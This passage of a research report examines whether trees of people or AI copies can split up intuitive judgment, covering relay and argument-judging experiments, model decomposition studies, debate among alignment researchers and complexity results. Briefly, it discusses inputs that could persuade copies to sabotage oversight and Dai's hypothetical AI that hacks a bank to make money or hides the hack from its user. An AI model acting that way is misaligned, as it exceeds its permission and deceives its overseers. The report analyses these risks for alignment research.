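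The grammar task is harder to classify. Hints about better ways to reason helped there too but didn't close the gap, yet a short procedure might do well. Changing one letter in the middle of a string alters two pairs of neighbouring letters, so checking each pair against the 15 examples should catch many of the illegal strings. Familiar pairs also explained a good part of people's performance in the earlier experiments. GPT-4o's loss is therefore weak evidence that its judgment could not be put into words.

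The third possibility is that developers had not trained the models to reason about such things. If reasoning in words were itself harmful, every model should do worse, and several don't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nothing on the grammars, and DeepSeek-V4 moved the opposite way from most models on "some". However, these models also differ in size, training data and general ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training in reasoning. A better test would train one model to reason about many grammars and many faces, then test it on new ones. If the harm disappeared for grammars but not for faces, that would be evidence that the harm came from a lack of training for grammars and from a limit of language for faces.

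### Why one reasoner is not a tree

A model that reasons in words still has the whole problem, including any picture, when it answers, but people in a tree may have only their own question and other people's written replies. In the face task, all five candidates fitted the same seven-point description, so a person given only that description would choose correctly one time in five. GPT-4o got 51% right even when it reasoned, because it could still look at the photographs. A tree would need questions about much finer differences, and somebody would have to discover which ones work, as Biederman did with the chick sexer's help.

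A tree might also do better than a lone reasoner in other ways. Once a model writes down a simple rule, that rule influences everything it writes afterwards. Separate workers who never see each other's theories can't all inherit the same early mistake. A tree can also use a quick, unexplained answer as a leaf and reason only about what to do with it. Kou and colleagues did something close to this when they took answers from two models after 128 tokens of reasoning. The models recovered more of the everyday meanings and did no worse on questions that called for the literal one. But nobody had to work out why the early answer was better, so leaves of this kind would fail the understanding test.

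## What happened when work was split into small pieces?

Ought tested factored cognition by splitting up hard thinking among people. In its simplest experiment, a relay run between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers attempted problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that take both insight and a working program. One of the easier problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared page of notes and a shared code window, then handed both to somebody new. Ought (2018) wanted to see which strategies people would invent if nobody made them use a tree of questions.

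In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams solved four of 40 problems. The longest chain took 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, and it failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten-minute turns. One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. That player made the most progress when someone earlier had left a task that didn't require understanding the rest of the work, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

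Goldhaber and Evans concluded that the relay was "probably" less efficient than working alone. They were right to be cautious, because they had not run solo players for comparison, and the players spent 48 hours in total, about 72 minutes per problem. Fifteen of the problems got no more than five turns. Work on many problems therefore stopped before a lone programmer would have finished. Goldhaber, who led the project, said afterwards that he couldn't tell whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software.

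The relay also did not isolate the players, since they could all read the original problem. Earlier that year, Ought (2018) had planned a cleaner experiment with about five people. The plan was to compare workers who see only their own question with one person who does the whole breakdown. Researchers later ran a version of this experiment with a language model.

### The view from the office

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the relay's failure was predictable. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy, and thought that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people knew how badly people divide up mental work. He wrote that most bureaucrats are decent and want to help, but their organisations still go wrong because good coordination is scarce. For example, when a business owner needs a contract, the owner knows what the business wants and the lawyer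 knows the law, but Wentworth would expect an owner who also knew the law to write a much better contract. He added that a recursive scheme has to split an enormous number of subproblems, and a single one that nobody can split properly may ruin the result.

Wentworth wrote all this as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered view was kinder. A participant in the relay had told him that progress rarely accumulated, and that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. That account must be incomplete, because Goldhaber and Evans describe a problem on which players built quickly on each other's work and got the answer.

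Other researchers replied that the players had little practice and no agreed way of working. A human organisation has to teach a careful protocol to every new member, whereas developers can train one assistant and run many copies of it. Wentworth accepted this point, but said such protocols should then be central to the proposals and somebody should test them on people soon. He was less impressed by the suggestion that assistants trained only to do the task would have no office politics. Even if everyone in the tree were honest, he thought, a persuasive mistake could travel upwards because each person passes on what convinces them.

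One respondent had predicted before the first game that the relay would struggle, guessing that it would be more than 50 times slower on one hard problem. They therefore saw the result as little evidence against much larger trees.

The contract is better evidence than the relay because an owner and a lawyer can talk for hours. But the owner and the lawyer each know something the other doesn't, while copies of one assistant all know the same things. This shared knowledge should make it easier for the copies to understand each other, but it also means that if one copy has no feel for a chess position, none of them will.

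### Judging an argument without reading the text

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports a later experiment that did isolate people. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with short quotations. A second expert chose quotations that undermined each step. Each judge saw one step, but never the review, and estimated how likely the step was to hold. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step under it.

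On 49 claims, 24 of them true, this procedure gave the right verdict 69% of the time. Judges who saw only the claim were right 55% of the time, and those who saw quotations but no subclaims were right 65% of the time, so the second layer of the tree added little accuracy. The 69% figure is generous because Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and two other methods gave 59% and 55%. The version that scored 69% was also very cautious, accepting only one of the 25 false claims but rejecting 14 of the 24 true ones.

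Ought thought the results showed that judges who see one step at a time can tell some good arguments from bad ones, but that the method was brittle and bigger trees should help. It listed as weaknesses that its own employees wrote both the claims and the trees, with instructions to pick claims that suited trees of this size, and that some judges saw more than one step of the same tree. The experiment also had no comparison group of ordinary readers who read the whole review, which would have taken each of them a few minutes. The experts who read it supplied the right answers, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy was lost by splitting the work.

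The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations in its favour called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as a reader could tell from several remarks elsewhere, including one that a character had finished college. With *S* for the claim, *q* for the quotation and *t* for the whole text, Ought described cases like this as follows:

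P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

A rebuttal could include at most 200 characters of quotation. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but sometimes the evidence that countered the misleading quotation was spread across the whole review, which could be 5,000 characters long.

### When somebody supplies the steps

Ought's relay players had to find their own way of dividing a problem. Splitting work is far easier when the researchers define the steps in advance, and language models have completed very long tasks this way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *D* discs the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 discs need 1,048,575. Models that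 wrote out the whole solution at once had failed beyond five or six discs. The researchers used a separate model call for each move, gave each call only the current position, and completed the 20-disc puzzle without a mistake.

Voting made this possible. For each move, the system kept asking fresh copies until one answer led every other by *k* votes, and threw away badly formatted replies because these often contain other errors too. If a copy is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer, the vote is right with probability:

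*P* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If each copy is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one error in a million moves. That gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. This is why small models were good enough. But voting makes things worse when the wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each copy is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers accuracy to 23%.

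In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that splitting work into isolated steps can fail on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. Two blocks of *n* pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt included the winning strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Most moves were easy, but on a few hard ones the model was wrong more than half the time and kept making the same error. With 15 pieces a side, or 255 moves, isolated calls to GPT-5.2 with voting failed in every run. The researchers then let the model sketch eight moves ahead whenever the isolated copies disagreed, and pooled the sketches that started from the current position and the one before. This version succeeded in all 50 runs.

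A worker can need to see some of the surrounding work even when its own step is fully specified. GPT-5.2 did better on the longer puzzles when it made as many moves as it could before starting a new call, instead of one move per call. But o4-mini generally did best with one move per call, at least among the methods without voting or looking ahead.

Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models fail on largely different moves. This qualifies the reply to Wentworth that copies of one assistant may coordinate better than strangers. Copies also share weaknesses, so consulting more of them doesn't help. A mixed team might do better but coordinate less easily.

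Neither puzzle requires much judgment, and a short computer program can solve both. Meyerson and colleagues say that they assumed the steps were given, and that how to find a good decomposition automatically is an open question.

### When the model has to find the steps

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports a comparison much like the one Ought had planned in 2018. The researchers gave a language model related to Claude 1.3 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether two bands have the same number of members. In one condition, the model wrote subquestions and answered them all in a single context, with the original question visible throughout. In another, a fresh copy of the model answered each subquestion without seeing the original question, and the model then combined the answers.

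They also measured whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. In one test, they planted mistakes in the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed, as it should if the model was relying on that reasoning. In another, they added misleading features to the prompt, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

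| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost to misleading prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once, after seeing examples | 79.7% | – | 10.5 points |
| Reason in words, then answer | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

Isolation therefore lowered accuracy by nearly four points. Writing the reasoning as subquestions made the model rely on it much more, even without isolation, but only isolation made the model resist misleading prompts, because a copy that never sees the user's suggestion can't be swayed by it. This helps the understanding test only partly, because reasoning can be faithful and still wrong, and the copy that combines the answers sees the original question and may disregard the other copies' answers.

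The average also obscures a loss on elementary science questions, where the model scored 85.7% when it worked in separate contexts and 88.0% when it answered at once. Radhakrishnan and colleagues chose two of their four question sets because they suit step-by-step work, and the science set wasn't one of them. The model is old and learned to split questions from only 14 worked examples, so the size of the loss is probably a poor guide to how current systems would do.

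Newer systems leave more of the splitting to the model. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a long document sits in a programming environment, and the model writes code to search it, cut it up and send pieces to other model calls instead of reading it directly. According to the survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GPT-5-mini working this way outperformed the larger GPT-5 reading normally on difficult tests with long documents, and each query cost less. Splitting the work helped when the answer had to combine information from all over a long text, but both methods were almost perfect at finding a single fact.

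Adding layers has not reliably improved ability. By default, the original experiments allowed only one level, so helpers could not call helpers of their own. When *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the work with two open models and deeper recursion, the models made redundant calls, lost track of the required format and took far longer. They had not been trained in the procedure, much as the relay players had not practised. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that have been trained in it. Such a model opens a fresh context for a subproblem, works only with what is in that context, and returns only the answer to the level above. Apart from the training, this is very close to an HCH tree.

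### When the answer depends on the whole

The facts in a long document are in particular places, so a model can find them piece by piece. But the skills this report is about, such as evaluating a chess position, seem to rest on an overall judgment, and very few experiments have split up a task like that.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) cut books into passages with a fixed rule and trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise each passage, then to summarise the summaries, until one remained. People rated these summaries without reading the book. Ratings from people who had read it would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. Anyone who doubted a fact in the final summary could trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original text.

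For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular new books, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a six and over 15% got a five, but on average its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree, because errors accumulated.

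Many of the summaries read like lists of events. Some also contained mistakes. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage and earlier summaries, reported a marriage proposal. More context would have fixed that. Wu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which small signs of love or resentment are spread so thinly through a book that none belongs in a chapter summary, although together they form a main theme. Anyone working only from those summaries would never learn of it. Each chapter could be checked for resentment, but someone would first have to suspect that it mattered.

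Ought's film reviews contained the same difficulty on a smaller scale. One reviewer spends a paragraph on the daily humiliations of a character named Ruth, who puts up with a racist at work, a truck belching smoke in traffic, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. It is hard to tell from any single sentence whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Ought expected larger trees to work for such passages but did not test this.

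Neither experiment gave the same worker the whole text for comparison. Wu and colleagues couldn't, because their model could read only about 1,500 words at a time. Their results therefore reflect both the harm from splitting the work and the weakness of a 2021 model. The comparison would be easy now that models can read an entire novel.

A direct test of rebuilt intuition needs a skill with checkable answers that the workers don't have. Judging chess middlegames would do, with a strict limit on how many moves anyone may try out, so that the tree can't succeed by search alone. An expert would judge each position at a glance, and three arrangements of weak players would try to match that judgment with equal hours of labour:

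- **Whole task:** one player studies the position without having to split anything.
- **Open breakdown:** one player writes subquestions and answers them all, with the position in view.
- **Isolated tree:** each player sees one subquestion and the replies to any questions they ask.

If players did better with the open breakdown than with the whole task, splitting would have helped. Any further loss in the isolated tree would be due to isolation, and the remaining gap between its results and the expert's would show how much of the intuition the questions had failed to capture. The players should practise for weeks with an agreed protocol, which would answer the main complaint about the relay, and nobody should have seen the test positions when writing the questions. The researchers could let half the teams interview the expert beforehand. They could also change one feature of a position and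 ask the players to predict how the verdict would change, to test whether anyone had understood it.

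## What is lost when no one may judge the whole case?

The experiments with film reviews and books could not show how much harm came from splitting the text and how much from the workers' own limits. In his objection to iterated amplification, Wei Dai predicts that splitting does harm by itself, even when every worker is an expert. Bilingual people have read and heard millions of sentences in context, which has changed the connections in their brains. Dai argues in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that they may be able to use what they learned only by taking in the same kind of input, a whole sentence with its context. If nobody in the tree may read a whole sentence, the tree loses this knowledge even though every worker has it.

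### One sentence in pieces

Suppose a tree has to translate "He gave up teaching because he can't bear children" into French. In the comments under Dai's post, Christiano sketched a procedure for such cases. The tree tries each way of splitting the sentence in two. For each split, some workers say what each part could mean and how plausible each meaning is, and others say how well the meanings fit together.

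One worker gets "can't bear children", without the subject, and puts the odds at 70 to 30 that it means being unable to have children rather than disliking them. Another reports that the rest gives a man's reason for leaving teaching. A third, who sees only these reports, guesses that infertility would be the reason in 1% of such cases and dislike in 30%. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 for infertility and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for dislike. Dislike is therefore about 13 times as likely, and the tree produces the correct translation, *ne supporte pas les enfants*.

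A bilingual person who read the whole sentence would probably not notice anything to decide. The tree succeeded because the first worker thought of both meanings. If that worker had reported only infertility, nobody higher up would have known to look for another meaning. Dai expects this to happen a lot, because people with a shallow grasp of a language often miss that a sentence is ambiguous. The workers would then interpret the sentence too literally without realising it.

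Dai also gave Christiano a harder sentence, which begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". Christiano's sketch produced one reading. He thought the tree would have to go much deeper to find the other one Dai had in mind, perhaps by searching a very large database for similar uses. If workers split every phrase in every possible way and never reuse an answer, a phrase of *n* words takes 3ⁿ⁻¹ questions about phrases, or about 1.2 billion for the full 20-word sentence. With a shared memory they need to consider only 210 different phrases, though they still have to compare the combinations. Christiano was optimistic because he found it very hard to get stuck in a game where someone names a task that seems hard to split and he suggests a way to split it.

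In a 2016 post on *capability amplification*, he had described a case where the tree does get stuck. Suppose someone's brain assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits at random, and the only way to learn the value for a string is to read it to them at one bit per second. If each worker lasts ten seconds, the tree can find the values for strings of up to ten bits but never for a string of eleven, however many workers it has, so it fails the reach test.

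Language is much more orderly than this, since the meaning of a sentence mostly follows from its words and grammar. Dai's objection therefore applies only to what does not follow from them, such as tone. That may be a small part of translation, but it is probably much of the difference between a good translator and a mediocre one.

### Why Christiano wanted small questions

Christiano ruled out the simple solution, letting somebody read the whole sentence, for security reasons. If a worker goes wrong at random once in a million days, other copies can outvote them. But some inputs, which Christiano called attacks, might mislead every copy. If a clever argument can persuade one copy to sabotage the work, it will also persuade ten copies who read it, so voting would fail as it did on the puzzle moves that every copy got wrong.

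Short questions help because there are fewer possible ones, so people have a better chance of finding any attacks in advance. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million (10⁸) questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. A person trying one question every 30 seconds could test about 200,000 in a working year, so 500 people could test 100 million.

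William Saunders works out what these limits allow in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A set of 10⁸ inputs covers any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or six pixels of a coarse grey image. A set of 10³⁰ covers seven words or 24 pixels. Ordinary English is more predictable than random words, so he estimates that the two limits allow about 10 and 38 words of it. The nine-word sentence about the teacher might just fit within the safer limit, but a paragraph would not. There are roughly 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions, too many for a worker under either limit to be free to look at whole boards.

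For this to work, questions also have to get simpler as the tree splits them. Christiano proposed measuring the complexity of a question *Q* by how rarely it would come up:

*k*(*Q*) = −log₂ *μ*(*Q*)

Here *μ*(*Q*) is the probability that a person who picks questions in many different ways would arrive at *Q*. Half the time, the person picks some question and then one of its subquestions. "When did it happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu, so it may come up more often than either. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as someone who sees it has less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the parent, which means it has to leave out about five bits of information about the parent.

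Christiano was sure this was not the right definition, but it makes the conflict with Dai's objection clear. The tree is more secure because its workers don't know the whole question, but a translator needs to know it.

### The impoverished overseer

Christiano accepted this loss in the post that Dai was answering, writing, "I propose to go on breaking tasks down anyway." He expected translations to get worse with each round of amplification, until the system might know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", which can answer only the billion most common questions.

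The system would then have to regain the skill from outside sources, such as dictionaries, translated texts and human translators, and keep what it learned in memory. Dai replied that the same problem applies to the translators. If the system shows them long passages, one might be an attack that corrupts them, and the system would then learn from corrupted people. If it shows them fragments, they can't use what they know. Christiano agreed that using outside knowledge means trading off benefits against risks, but thought his plan might at least keep that problem separate from training the agent.

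The plan also requires that enough copies of the impoverished overseer can still reason about anything. If they can, the questions each copy can answer form a core for all reasoning. People could write the answers in a giant table, and a system that consulted it often enough could produce arbitrarily sophisticated thought. If humans can reason about anything at all, some core must exist, because the set of all questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would be one. The difficulty is finding a core small enough to check. Christiano thought that amplification, if it works, would be about equally likely to use an explicit core that researchers understand or a messy one learned from people.

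Even if researchers understood every entry in the table, they might not understand the combined result of billions of lookups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, raised a similar worry in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He did not see how a large number of not-so-bright agents could together produce a powerful understanding, unless they were in effect running a program they did not understand. Christiano replied that he wanted to build weak agents that were not optimising for anything harmful, then combine them in ways that added ability without adding such optimisation. He was not arguing that a system is safe just because its parts are. The resulting system might be safe, but it would not pass the understanding test.

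### Large inputs or small ones?

Saunders thinks many readers confuse two kinds of overseer. A "high bandwidth" overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the input as time allows, and uses common sense. A "low bandwidth" overseer sees only inputs from a limited set and passes everything else along unread. That set is finite, so developers could record the person's answer to every input in a lookup table and replace the person with it. Saunders therefore advises anyone who doubts that copies of a lookup table could do a task to doubt that low bandwidth overseers could do it.

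The trade-off is between security and skill. People who read large inputs can use their tacit knowledge, and developers could build some version of such a system now. But one misled copy can mislead others, and a larger tree has more copies that might go wrong. Small inputs are easier to secure, but Saunders does not consider this learning to reason from humans, because humans would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would then learn the explicit version. He warns people who find the large-input version plausible not to count Christiano's confidence as further support for it, because Christiano thought the small-input version more likely to work.

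The experiments on splitting work call for the same caution. The relay players and the judges of film reviews could read far more than seven words, so their mixed results apply to trees with large inputs. Saunders argues that if large-input trees fail, small-input trees will fail too, so these results count more against the small-input version, which Christiano preferred.

Dai suggested in the comments under Saunders's post that a large-input tree could be used only to write the core of reasoning for a small-input tree. Another comment explained how this could be safe enough, since a tree of 10¹⁵ copies might be large enough for the job but small enough to avoid a security failure that would be likely with 10²⁰. If each copy had a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of becoming corrupted, the smaller tree would have a 0.1% chance of containing a corrupted copy, while the larger one would contain about 100.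 However, a corrupted tree could write a core that also misleads the people who check it.

### Requests also have a meaning

Dai was mainly concerned with the knowledge people use when they try to help someone, and used translation as an analogy for it. A helper works out what the other person means, what they would object to and when to check with them, and most people can't explain how they do this. If a tree splits up that work too, it may lose the overseer's sense of what the user wants as well as the ability to translate. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI hacks into a bank without realising that the user would think this wrong.

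Christiano replied that the hack would be a failure of competence. He was trying to rule out a worse failure, in which an AI hides the hack because it knows the user would stop it. He agreed that a small core could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors, but hoped to find one that would get better at this as the tree grew. He called Dai's post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work. The distinction between incompetence and concealment matters for safety, but an assistant that means well and misunderstands its instructions still fails the reach test.

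Splitting a request can also remove a caution that one person would have kept in mind. In Christiano's example, one worker answers "What does the user want?" and the next answers "What behavior is best according to those values?" The second worker may treat a rough guess about the user as certain and so see no reason to ask the user anything. Christiano recommended asking what to do *given* a best guess about the user's values. Dai misread this example at first and estimated that more than 80% of readers had probably misread it too. These readers knew the subject well and had the whole post. Workers who each get only one written question would probably misunderstand each other more often.

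The commenter zhukeepa described an awkward friend who carried slips of paper with clever replies and read from them on dates. Telling him to stop is easy, but explaining what is wrong with it well enough to prevent the next similar mistake is much harder. Christiano accepted that such examples are evidence that people have a lot of implicit knowledge, but he did not accept that an AI must think about the world as people do to be safe.

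### Where would new intuitions come from?

Workers in a tree can't use the intuitions they already have, and Rafael Harth argues that new ones are also hard to acquire in a tree. In *Intuition*, Harth denies that intuition is a separate way of thinking. When someone reads "8 × 5", the word "forty" comes to mind, and they can't observe the steps that produced it. The same is true of picturing a hammer or running to catch a ball. Harth thinks people call a result intuitive when they can't justify it afterwards, so the mathematician Ramanujan's sudden answers were special mainly because they took so much hidden work.

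On this view, even careful reasoning in words is a series of hidden steps, which Harth calls cognitive primitives. A tree can reorder these steps but can't split them further. People gain new ones through talent and experience, often over a whole career. If mastery took 10,000 hours, a figure Harth mentions but doubts, it would take 40,000 turns of 15 minutes. A large tree could easily supply that many turns, but each would go to a different copy starting afresh, so none of the copies would become a master.

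Christiano's 2016 post also uses the example of general relativity, which came up in the discussion of HCH. Workers who each work for only one day have to write a very good textbook on the theory. If nobody can learn the theory in a day, the group has to write clear and correct sentences about something none of its members understands. Christiano thought this sounded like a hard problem.

Harth later added that people ask better questions as they come to understand a problem, so their progress compounds. In a simple model, each answer increases a person's understanding by a fraction *c*, and after *t* answers it has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)ᵗ. Suppose a worker in a tree has time for only 20 answers, but they are excellent and each adds 10%. The worker's understanding grows by a factor of 6.7. A lone thinker who gains only 0.01% from each answer would catch up after about 19,000 answers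 and could then keep going. The model sets no limit on growth and assumes the worker can't pass this understanding on. Harth thinks workers can pass on only part of it, because everything has to go through text.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, pointed out that much of what people know comes to mind without anyone asking for it. A programmer can rely on the imperfect rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, because seeing a file path will remind them of the exception. Someone who has been silent in a meeting may speak up when a colleague suggests an idea that the silent person tried last week without success. In factored cognition, that person would have handed in a report and left before the suggestion came up. For this reason, Byrnes was "cautiously pessimistic" about decomposition. Harth had reached a similar conclusion but thought the problem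 might still have a solution.

One solution would be to show each new finding to other workers and ask whether it reminds them of anything. In chess, comparing 1,000 findings with a master's 50,000 patterns would take 50 million checks. A discrimination net could reduce this to a few dozen tests per finding, but only for patterns that somebody had already listed. In the book experiment, asking more people about the scattered signs of resentment might have helped, but only if some of them had seen enough of the book to recognise the theme.

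### Putting the experience back

The simplest reply to Harth is to start with an expert, and Harth agrees that this would give the tree a respectable set of primitives. This approach passes the reach test for cases the expert could already judge, if the expert may see the whole case. It also saves work, because one glance can replace thousands of questions. But it fails the understanding test wherever the expert just recognises the answer. A billion copies of a grandmaster would still have only one grandmaster's feel for a position, though they could outplay the original by using a different skill, searching further ahead.

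Shared memory would let the workers keep what they learn. In the most elaborate scheme in Christiano's 2016 post, they can write to a large external memory and send each other pointers to its contents instead of long messages. This passes the reach test for any skill that people can capture in written lessons, including lessons they draw from data by writing down hypotheses. Speed is less promising. A worker who spends ten seconds on each entry can read only 90 in a 15-minute turn, so a memory of 50,000 chess patterns needs a very good index. Shared memory offers the best chance of passing the understanding test because an entry can include the reason for a lesson, though an entry that records only that Y tends to follow X would still fail.

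Distillation avoids the problem of short lives because a model in training can learn from millions of answers without starting over every 15 minutes. Workers in the next round could then consult an assistant with intuitions that no person has. This could pass the cost test, although Dai noted that learning to do a task through explicit reasoning may be harder than learning the skill directly. In 2018, machines could learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but Dai knew of none that could learn to translate by applying linguistics. Language models have made that example look dated, but the same problem could arise with other skills.

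Distillation improves reach less, because a model that learns to predict the tree's answers mostly makes existing knowledge faster to use. The model could not recover the random function if the tree had never seen values for long strings. Distillation also fails the understanding test when nobody can follow how the model reaches its answers. A developer could give the model new experience by training it on translations that readers had approved, or on games won and lost. That might pass the reach and cost tests, but it is outcome training, which the tree was supposed to replace.

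## Can a tree of people emulate a trained neural network?

A neural network that judges chess positions or translates sentences works by arithmetic, which people can also do. In principle, a tree of people could therefore match any skill a network has learned by taking the network's numbers and working through the sums. Nobody proposes to do this, and matching a skill this way is far from matching it efficiently or understanding it.

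### One neuron at a time

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers and multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight. It then adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. In one common design, the neuron passes on the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold, or zero if the total falls short. For three inputs *x*, three weights *w* and a threshold *t*:

output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ − *t*)

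Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the weights are 0.5, −1.2 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.6. The products are 1.0, −1.2 and 1.2. They add up to 1.0, which is 0.4 above the threshold, so the neuron outputs 0.4.

Without the threshold, this would be the same kind of formula as the one for the nurse's worry. Stacking many such formulas would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Thresholds let one input change the effect of another. For example, if two cues, *a* and *b*, are each either present (1) or absent (0), one neuron can compute max(0, *a* + *b*) and another max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). Subtracting twice the second result from the first gives 1 if exactly one cue is present and 0 otherwise, which no weighted sum of *a* and *b* can do.

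In the tree, each person gets one neuron, with its weights, its threshold and a list of the neurons that supply its inputs. They ask other people for the input values, do the arithmetic and pass the result up. People at the bottom read the inputs directly, for instance whether there is a White pawn on e4. If everyone rounds their numbers as the computer does, the person at the top gets exactly the network's answer. People can also do the other operations that language models use, such as multiplying or dividing computed values and looking up exponentials in a printed table.

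### How much a tree can compute

Computer scientists call a system universal if it can carry out any computation, given enough steps and memory. A careful person with enough time and paper is universal in this sense, and may not even need the paper. In *Force multiplier*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a man with no special training in mental arithmetic who multiplied two ten-digit numbers in his head in seven hours. He used a set of photographs to help him remember intermediate results. Aaronson says the same method would work for any calculation, though thousands of times more slowly than with better tools.

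Complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory they need as they get larger, gives a rough idea of what a tree adds to one such person. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses it to study a scheme in which two AI systems argue and a human picks the winner. The paper replaces the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Answering alone, this judge can solve the class of problems called P. If the judge only has to check a proposed answer, it can handle NP, the problems where a correct "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to check. With a long enough debate between perfect players, it can handle PSPACE, the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.

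Irving and colleagues noted that amplification matches a different definition of PSPACE, as recursion to a polynomial depth. For example, to count the primes below 2³⁰ (about a billion), each person splits their range in half, asks two others to count the primes in one half each, and adds the replies. The tree has only 30 levels, but it has about a billion leaves, and at each leaf someone checks whether a single number is prime.

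In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger proved that plain HCH can solve any problem in PSPACE by having people imitate a Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a head that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a tape. Each person receives the whole tape, carries out one step and hands the new tape to the next person, so the tape must be short enough for one person to read.

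Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, got around this limit by never sending the tape. Each question concerns one square at one moment, such as which symbol lies to the left of the head after step 1,000,000, and the answer depends on a few questions about the step before. Even in a very long run, a step number takes only a few digits to write. This showed that plain HCH can reach a larger class, EXP. The result is consistent with the earlier description because this tree is as deep as the machine's run is long. Nobody remembers earlier answers, so the questions multiply at every level, and a run of 100 steps could need more than 10³⁰ of them.

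Strong HCH removes the limit on memory, because people can send each other pointers to stored text. Hubinger has them store the tape as a chain in which each square has pointers to its two neighbours. One person can then carry out a step by looking at a single square, however long the tape is. His revised list includes the following results, all of them minimums:

| Class | What it contains | What reaches it |
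|---|---|---|
| P | Problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Training a model to imitate a person's answers |
| PSPACE | Problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Problems a computer can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 raised to a polynomial | Amplification with plain HCH |
| NEXP | Problems where a computer can check a proof of "yes" in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
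| R | Problems that some program can always settle in a finite time | Amplification with strong HCH |

These proofs assume an idealised person who can solve any problem in P, and a perfectly trained model. Irving and colleagues called their results "analogies only". A commenter under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that people can solve small cases of logic problems that probably lie outside P, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. Emulating a trained network also requires far less than solving every problem in these classes, because the network is a fixed, finite list of arithmetic operations. Any tree that can solve every problem in P can work through that list, though whether this is practical depends on the list's length.

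### What the sums would cost

If a person takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total, they can do 720,000 multiplications in a working year of 2,000 hours. A small network might have five rows of 500 neurons, where the bottom row holds the inputs and each neuron above that row takes a value from every neuron in the row directly below it. This network has 4 × 500 × 500 weights, or one million, so using each weight once would take about 1.4 years of labour.

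That figure assumes people post their results where everyone in the row above can read them. Plain HCH, which has no shared memory, could still solve the problem, but each person in the top row would ask 500 people for values, each of those would ask 500 more, and different branches would repeat the same sums. This would take about 31 trillion multiplications, or 43 million years of labour.

If a language model uses 100 billion weights for each token, one token would take about 139,000 years of labour, and a 300-token answer about 42 million years. The chess network that played at grandmaster level without searching has only 270 million weights, but a single evaluation would still take at least 375 years. If somebody had written down a chess master's discrimination net, a clerk could work through it in a few minutes.

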